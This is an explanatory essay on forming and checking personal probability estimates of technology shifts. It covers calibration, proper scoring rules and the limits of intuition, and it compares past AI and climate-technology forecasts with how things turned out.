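# Estimating the probability of a technology shift: how to form, check and state a personal estimate, and how far gut feeling can be trusted

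## What a personal probability is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A probability forecast of a technology shift is a number for how likely a major technological change is by a given date. Investors, engineers, officials and people choosing a career rely on such numbers, or on vaguer judgements, because they have to decide before the answer is known. Some forecasters calculate the probability, but many more give a gut-feeling estimate, meaning one made without an explicit calculation, a model or a count of how often similar things happened before.

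Some of the questions look much easier to answer than others. One is whether at least half of US firms will report using AI in the Census Bureau's business survey by 31 December 2030. The survey already exists, and anyone will be able to look up the answer. Another is whether AI that outperforms professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations will exist by the end of 2040. That has never happened and can happen only once. A person can answer "30%" to either question, and it is fair to ask what the 30% would mean.

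### Degrees of belief and bets

A personal probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this interpretation of probability independently in the late 1920s. According to Gillies's *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote first, in 1926, but de Finetti published first, in 1930. On their view, two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, so any probability of human-level AI is a particular person's estimate.

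Putting a number on a belief requires a way to measure its strength. Ramsey considered measuring it by how intensely a person feels convinced, but rejected this because people feel almost nothing about things they take for granted, such as that the bread they are eating is not poisonous. He argued that the strength of a belief shows in how far a person will act on it. A bet is one such action, and the odds a person will accept provide the number.

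In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a man to name a number q for some event, and she picks a stake S. He pays her qS, and she pays him S if the event happens. She may also pick a negative S, which reverses the payments, and he has to name q before he knows which side of the bet he will take. He would name a low number if he knew he was buying the bet and a high one if he knew he was selling it. Since he doesn't know which he will be doing, his safest choice is the number at which he would take either side.

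A probability can also be expressed as odds, as in betting. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 75% is odds of 3:1, and 20% is 1:4. Odds make differences near certainty easier to see. Going from 95% to 99% adds only four percentage points, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

A person's betting numbers are coherent if no opponent can use them to build a sure win. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, imagined someone who sets 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 on a win, a draw and a loss in the same contest. An opponent who backs all three pays 90 liras and collects 100 whatever happens. If the numbers are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent takes the other side of each bet, receives 110 liras and pays out 100. The person avoids a sure loss only if the numbers add up to 1. The Ramsey–De Finetti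 theorem generalizes this result by showing that betting numbers are coherent if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. So if someone gives probabilities that half of US firms will first report AI use before 2029, that they will do so in 2029 or 2030, and that they will not do so by the end of 2030, the three should sum to 1.

However, a person's probabilities can be perfectly coherent even if the person knows nothing about the subject. De Finetti used to have his students set probabilities for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football than anyone else in the room.

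The betting reading also has limits. The stakes must be small relative to the person's wealth but large enough to make the person think. Gillies doubts that bets can measure belief in a universal scientific law. A real bet on 2040 would tie up the money for fourteen years. De Finetti conceded that an exact degree of belief is a fiction, though a useful one for the mathematics. Ramsey partly moved away from his first version in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929. He dropped the psychological reading and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

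The main alternative is to define a probability as a long-run frequency. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, which anyone can check by repeatedly drawing a ball and putting it back. De Finetti objected that the long-run frequency is the wrong thing to care about even where it exists. Suppose that infant mortality falls year after year towards zero. The limiting frequency of deaths over an endless series of births is then zero, and an insurer who used it to price this year's policies would go bankrupt. The insurer needs a forecast for a finite number of particular children.

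Frequencies also depend on which cases one counts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who sorted patients differently could have given her a different one. Höltgen concludes that every probability is the output of some method that turns a few features of the situation into a number. He does not think the method requires anyone to hold a belief, since a simple machine could run it, but he allows that people do something similar, more loosely, when they judge.

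There is no urn or series of births for the 2040 question, so the frequency reading is of little use and we are left with degree of belief. People still dispute whether anyone should put a number on an unprecedented event at all. You also can't tell from the number how much the person knows. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a coin known to be fair with one that is probably biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% for both.

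### Calibration, discrimination and overprecision

The porter's advantage over the students lay in how well his numbers fitted the results. Calibration is one part of that fit: the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen. Höltgen starts from a looser condition, which is that over some set of events the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur:

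$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

$p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The familiar version, that 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen, applies the same condition separately to each group of equal forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that each of ten new technologies will arrive by a set date, and six arrive in time. Forecaster A says 60% every time. Forecaster B says 80% for five of them, of which four arrive, and 40% for the other five, of which two arrive. Both are calibrated under either version of the condition, but only B's forecasts give any indication of which technologies to expect. B shows discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

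Discrimination matters because people act on forecasts one at a time. In Höltgen's example, a person minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so they should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. A forecaster who repeats the local average every morning can be perfectly calibrated, but the person relying on the forecasts will carry the umbrella either every day or never.

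Forecaster C sorts the ten technologies into the same two groups as B but says 95% where B says 80%, and 10% where B says 40%. Four of the five technologies C puts at 95% arrive, and so do two of the five C puts at 10%. C's error is overprecision, which means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for what one knows.

Overprecision is different from hype, which means giving technological change probabilities that are too high, and from dismissal, which means giving it probabilities that are too low. C's ten numbers add up to 5.25, but six technologies arrived, so C also leans slightly towards dismissal. If C had said 25% instead of 10%, the numbers would add up to exactly 6 and the lean would disappear. But the technologies given 95% would still arrive only 80% of the time, and those given 25% would arrive 40% of the time. C would be too confident that the likely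 technologies will arrive and too confident that the unlikely ones won't, and the two errors would cancel in the total. Someone who says 90% and 50% for the same two groups shows hype without overprecision, because the numbers are no further apart than B's but each is ten points too high.

Calibration applies in the same way to ranges of dates. Suppose a person gives a range of years for the arrival of each of ten technologies and claims to be 80% sure of each range. Four technologies arrive within their ranges, three arrive earlier and three arrive later. The estimates are neither too early nor too late overall, but the ranges are right only half as often as claimed. The remedy is to widen the ranges, since moving them all earlier or later would not help.

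### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A single score can take in both calibration and discrimination. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau, after more than half a century in which meteorologists had failed to agree on how to grade a forecast. The Brier score for yes-or-no events is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

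$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened, and takes its logarithm. With the sign turned so that lower is again better, it is

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

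According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users by the Brier score, while Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

Some scoring formulas reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a site awarded forecasters the probability they had put on what happened, so that 0.7 on the right answer earned 0.7 points. A person who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, but would expect 0.70 by claiming to be certain of it. *Scoring Rules* presents the squared terms in Brier's formula as the fix, because they remove the gain from pushing a forecast all the way to 0 or 1.

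The algebra is short. A person who believes p but reports q expects a Brier penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The reported probability q does not affect p(1 − p), and the remaining term is zero only when q equals p. Under the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest when the report is honest. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits Brier with showing that the quadratic score cannot be gamed. For someone who believes 70%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are 0.61, 0.76 and infinity.

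The three forecasters come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Five questions, four arrivals | Five questions, two arrivals | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| C | 95% | 10% | 0.256 | 0.81 |

C does worse than A, who made no attempt to tell the ten technologies apart. To see why, one can split the Brier score into two parts, as Höltgen notes. One part is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave a group of events and the share of the group that happened. This is zero for A and B, and 0.056 for C. The other part depends only on how well the groups separate arrivals from non-arrivals, and it is 0.24 for A and 0.20 for both B and C. So C's knowledge of the field lowers the score by 0.04, but C's overprecision raises it by 0.056. On the logarithmic score, nearly all of C's penalty comes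 from the technology C put at 95% that never arrived and the two C put at 10% that did.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose a person estimates a 30% probability that half of US firms will report using AI by the end of 2030, and it happens. This does not show that the estimate was wrong, because three in ten of the events to which a calibrated person gives a 30% probability happen, and this may be one of them. If it had not happened, that would not have shown the estimate was right either. A single outcome can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%, because only those rule an outcome out.

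A single outcome is still some evidence. If one colleague gave an event a 5% probability, another gave it 50%, and it happens, the outcome favours the higher estimate by ten to one. Their logarithmic scores on the question then differ by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. This evidence deserves little weight, because the colleague who said 50% may have been guessing, and events that really are unlikely sometimes happen. Höltgen argues for judging someone's policy for forecasting and deciding rather than the single case.

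That is also why one-off events can be scored. Neither the calibration condition nor either formula requires the events to resemble each other. Each election or product launch happens only once, but a person who forecasts two hundred of them has a record, and the 2030 and 2040 questions can be added to it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with Samotsvety, a team of prize-winning forecasters, and an imagined forecast of 17% that Joe Biden would be impeached. He would either be impeached or not, but if events the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, an oil trader who relies on its numbers will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random or always adds five points.

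Ten forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck, and even a longer record may not carry over to new kinds of question. In arguing that we can expect a calibrated person to stay calibrated, Höltgen assumes that the new questions are like the old ones, as if drawn from the same pool. A record of forecasts about elections and interest rates is some evidence of how a person handles uncertainty, but we have to judge how far it applies to their forecasts about AI in 2040.

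## How far a gut-feeling estimate can be trusted

Few people who give a probability for AI in 2040 have calculated it; they give a number that comes to mind and feels about right. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much such judgements are worth. Two of the leading opponents were Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, and Gary Klein, who had studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years they found that they mostly agreed.

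### Regularity and feedback

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He came away with a strong sense of how well each would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

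Klein's formative experience was with the commanders of firefighting companies. Under time pressure, the commanders usually thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to narrow their choice to two and compare them. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another option only if they couldn't fix the first. They had learned which option to think of from more than a decade of experience.

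Kahneman and Klein adopted the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the person has learned from similar situations. A commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse arises in the same way as noticing that a friend looks tired. Such a feeling can be reliable only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to predict the outcomes and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

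A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but the better bets win more often, and players learn to recognise them with practice. Share prices are different because a price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected and took their illness as confirmation.

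The two conditions fit what the psychologist James Shanteau found when he compared professions in 1992. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters showed expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were expert at some parts of their work and not at others.

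Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how sure they feel, because both kinds come to mind in the same way and nothing marks the correct ones. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. Someone who has read five articles about the same product demonstration may feel much surer than someone who has read one, despite having little more evidence.

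People also answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. When told that a student called Julie read fluently at age four, most people immediately imagine final university grades about as impressive as her early reading. They judge how precocious she was and convert that into a grade, even though early reading only weakly predicts university grades. Someone asked about AI in 2040 could do the same by judging how impressive today's systems seem. That would tend to make people overestimate AI if the systems impress them, and dismiss it if they have just watched one make a silly mistake.

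### Technology shifts under the two conditions

The question about US firms does fairly well on regularity. The share of firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, and it must pass through the numbers in between to reach 50%. The 2040 question does much worse because its outcome has never happened, so no one has seen how possible cues, such as test results or how much companies are investing, relate to it.

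Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts are made, to a good approximation, in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They ask the reader to suppose that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. History would almost certainly have taken another course, but nobody can say which one.

This seems too strong to apply to every long-range forecast. Kahneman and Klein infer it largely from experts' failure to beat novices, but experts can miss weak regularities that are real. They accept that simple formulas sometimes beat chance where people do not. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied the experts they had in mind, later took a more moderate position. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues argue that predictability falls with time but at different rates for different things, and they study slow-moving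 variables to give forecasters a fair chance. The share of firms using AI is arguably such a variable over four years, but this is harder to say of a technology that might arrive through a sudden advance.

Slow feedback is a problem for both questions. A person who makes a forecast for 2040 will wait fourteen years for one result, and few people could learn a skill at that pace. In forecasting tournaments, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that these tournaments work well for short-run events that anyone can verify, but that debates about the long term tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

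Working in the field only partly solves this. An engineer who trains AI models may learn within days whether a change has worked, and could develop excellent intuitions about such changes. But they have never seen the outcome of a forecast about AI that outperforms people in every profession. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise. Kahneman thinks it helps explain overconfidence, because people gain confidence from success at short-term tasks and carry it over to long-term ones, where the feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

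### What the calibration studies found

Weather forecasters have close to ideal conditions for learning to estimate probabilities, since they forecast rain every day and soon find out whether it fell. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) compared several years of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service in Chicago with the weather that followed, and found the forecasts very well calibrated. But the skill is narrow, and Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are more successful with routine temperature and rain than with hail.

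Most people who take part in calibration experiments have had no such practice. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips (1982) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges for unfamiliar quantities. If someone is 98% sure of each range, the true value should fall outside about 2% of the time, but in many of the experiments it did so more than 20% of the time, so the ranges were far too narrow (overprecision).

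People are also overconfident in single predictions. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, they do no better than someone who answers 50% to everything.

Expertise does not reliably fix this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, these people were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

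Don Moore and colleagues (2017) found more reason for optimism in a three-year tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points on average, and by about one point among those who received training and worked in teams. But the events they forecast were much nearer than 2040, and they could find out how they had done.

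People can be well calibrated even about a subject as hard to predict as world politics, because an unpredictable environment mainly limits discrimination and doesn't force anyone to be overprecise. Forecaster A in the earlier example was calibrated without being able to tell which technologies were more likely to arrive in time. But A did need to know that about 60% of such technologies arrive in time, and there is no agreed base rate for the 2040 question.

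A good record in geopolitics also does not guarantee good forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people picked for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, gave only a 2.3% probability to the gold-level performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

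### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, surveyed the public about human extinction and found that the form of the answer made an enormous difference to people's estimates. It would make little difference if a gut feeling contained a definite probability. The survey accompanied FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters in the tournament estimated threats to humanity and explained their judgements. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

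FRI also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates. They first answered in percentages, and their median answers lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

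| Group and form of answer | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 0.38% | 1% |
| Public, percentage | 2% | 5% |
| Public, 1 in X with examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

The public's median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and its median for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000. An answer in the form "1 in X" is still a probability, although people often describe the change from percentages to this form as a switch to odds. Probabilities and odds are almost the same for very small numbers.

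The most obvious possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. In Kahneman and Klein's example, one group first says whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group does the same with $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers should differ by about $35,000. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them. In FRI's survey, the lightning and presidency examples may have pulled answers down, but a percentage scale may equally have kept people's first answers above 1%.

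The Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer form and added the examples at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the very unlikely events as percentages and another group more common events as "1 in X".

The form may matter on its own. People generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to convey that a risk is small might therefore accept "1%" but find "1 in 100" alarming, and write a number much larger than 100. This mechanism is a guess, and it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000 unless the examples also had an effect.

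Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described a follow-up in which FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several people chose the lowest number that remained. They might have believed that number, or they might only have meant that the risk was very low. Karger thinks that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the probability at about 15%.

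At the time of the interview, FRI had not repeated the comparison with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be very large, since superforecasters' answers might fall by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million. Early results from an experiment led by FRI collaborator Pavel Atanasov suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. But he had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up.

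FRI's results matter more for someone who gives a 1% or 2% chance to a technology arriving very soon than for someone who gives 30% on the 2030 or 2040 question. FRI tested questions where many people think the answer is close to zero, and a percentage scale has far more room around 30%. The results therefore don't show that a 30% estimate would fall sharply if someone asked for it in another form. A person who answers 1% or 2% may mean only "very unlikely", and one way to check is to ask whether they really think the technology's arrival is thousands of times likelier than dying from lightning.

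### The case for intuition

The best argument for trusting intuition is that people sometimes know things that no model or textbook contains. Researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but the researchers identified the cues by taking them through particular cases. Some of the cues were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a rule based on adult patients would have been misleading. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues became part of a training programme.

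Similarly, someone who has spent years installing software in banks may sense that a new tool will spread more slowly than its makers expect, and may be right long before the delay appears in a survey. If they dropped the hunch because they had no calculation to support it, their forecast would lose information.

Kahneman and Klein list demanding requirements for replacing human judgement with an algorithm: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a set of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. The 2040 question has no set of closely similar cases, and it is itself about changing conditions. Skilled forecasters who use calculations still have to judge which past cases to count and how far to trust the result.

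But these are also reasons to distrust intuition about 2040. The nurses saw many sick infants and learned which of them had infections. A forecaster without similar cases has had nothing to learn from either, so the weakness of the models is not evidence that intuition is better.

People also rarely judge more accurately than formulas when both are available. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule on the same kind of case. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and people were more accurate in only 8. The rules were often wrong too. Much of their advantage came from consistency, because people who see the same information twice often reach different conclusions.

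In an older experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The cases came from a pool of 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each score and built a formula for each clinician from those weights. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The clinicians knew enough to provide the basis for a useful formula, but they applied that knowledge inconsistently.

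### Intuition as one input

One compromise is to lay out the evidence first and then consult the gut as one input among several. A study of skin disease that Larrick and Feiler describe partly tests this. Physicians diagnosed patients from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. All the listed features were present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Residents, who were the least experienced, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before looking at the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse when they read the list first. They already had a routine for picking out what mattered, and the list seems to have drawn their attention to features they would rightly have ignored.

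So putting the evidence first can hinder someone with a trained eye. But on the 2040 question everyone is closer to the residents, because nobody has had the cases or the feedback that trained the dermatologists. The result gives some support to the compromise for technology forecasts, though diagnosing a skin condition from a photograph is a very different task. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know whether thinking hard about an unlikely event produces a better estimate than answering without much thought.

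Anchoring can distort a gut feeling formed after reading the evidence. If the evidence includes a famous expert's date for human-level AI, the gut feeling may be little more than that date with a small adjustment. A person who wants an independent gut estimate should write down a number before reading anyone else's, and then consider whether the evidence changes it.

If a person calculates 20% for the 2030 question but still feels the answer is 60%, the nurses' case suggests looking for the cue behind the feeling. Averaging the two numbers would treat the feeling as a second measurement without checking where it came from. The person may realise that several of their clients have just bought AI tools, and can then ask whether those clients are typical of US firms and whether the survey would already have counted them. If they find only a general sense that everything is moving fast, they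 have little reason to move the calculated number far, however strong the feeling is.

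## How past forecasts of technology turned out

Many technology forecasts gave dates that have now passed, so they can be compared with what happened. This partly makes up for the feedback that someone forecasting AI in 2040 doesn't yet have. If past forecasts usually put changes too early or too late, that would be a reason to adjust a new estimate.

### The resolved tournament questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions about extinction and about events only a few years away. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in 2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

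Four of the AI results surprised both groups of forecasters. Three were scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
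| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

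Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

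Anyone whose 2030 estimate for the question about US firms is far from the extrapolated trend should therefore have a reason. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply.

The institute also checked whether short-run accuracy could help settle disputes about the long run. It compared each participant's accuracy with the risks that person saw by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions over three years are a weak test, but so far there is little reason to put more trust in someone's forecasts about AI in 2040 because they forecast the benchmarks well.

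### AI forecasts scored in 2026

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026, he thought his numbers had mostly been too low.

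Some of Todd's evidence comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, and Todd joined it in August 2025. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than those of most of the panel. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

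The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterwards. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the jump is less dramatic than it sounds because GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for 2030 by solving only four more problems than the best earlier models.

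Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, and took a rise from 2% to 4% as a sign that 10% would become 12%. He now thinks 20% would have been the better guess.

People who expected rapid AI progress made more accurate forecasts of benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Half of these people expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

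| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
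| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. The survey had given respondents a starting figure several months old, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters made a similar error for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

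The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

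On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says they can, and the company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though with some controversy. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that, at the time of the announcement, nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it.

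Todd said in late October that the result still awaited formal validation and that this could take several years. The Lean version removes much of the usual doubt about a long proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. For now, the best score for the 2054 forecast is "very probably wrong". The same caution applies to the hundreds of further open problems that OpenAI claims to have solved.

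### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger marks the forecast as missed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The headcount shows that his advice was bad, but it is weaker evidence about his prediction, because software could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals kept hiring them for their other work.

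Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and possibly almost all of it in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that this had not come true after seven months, even when read generously as a claim about Anthropic's own code. AI Forecast Ledger records two more misses for 2025: Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025, as Redwood Research notes, that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

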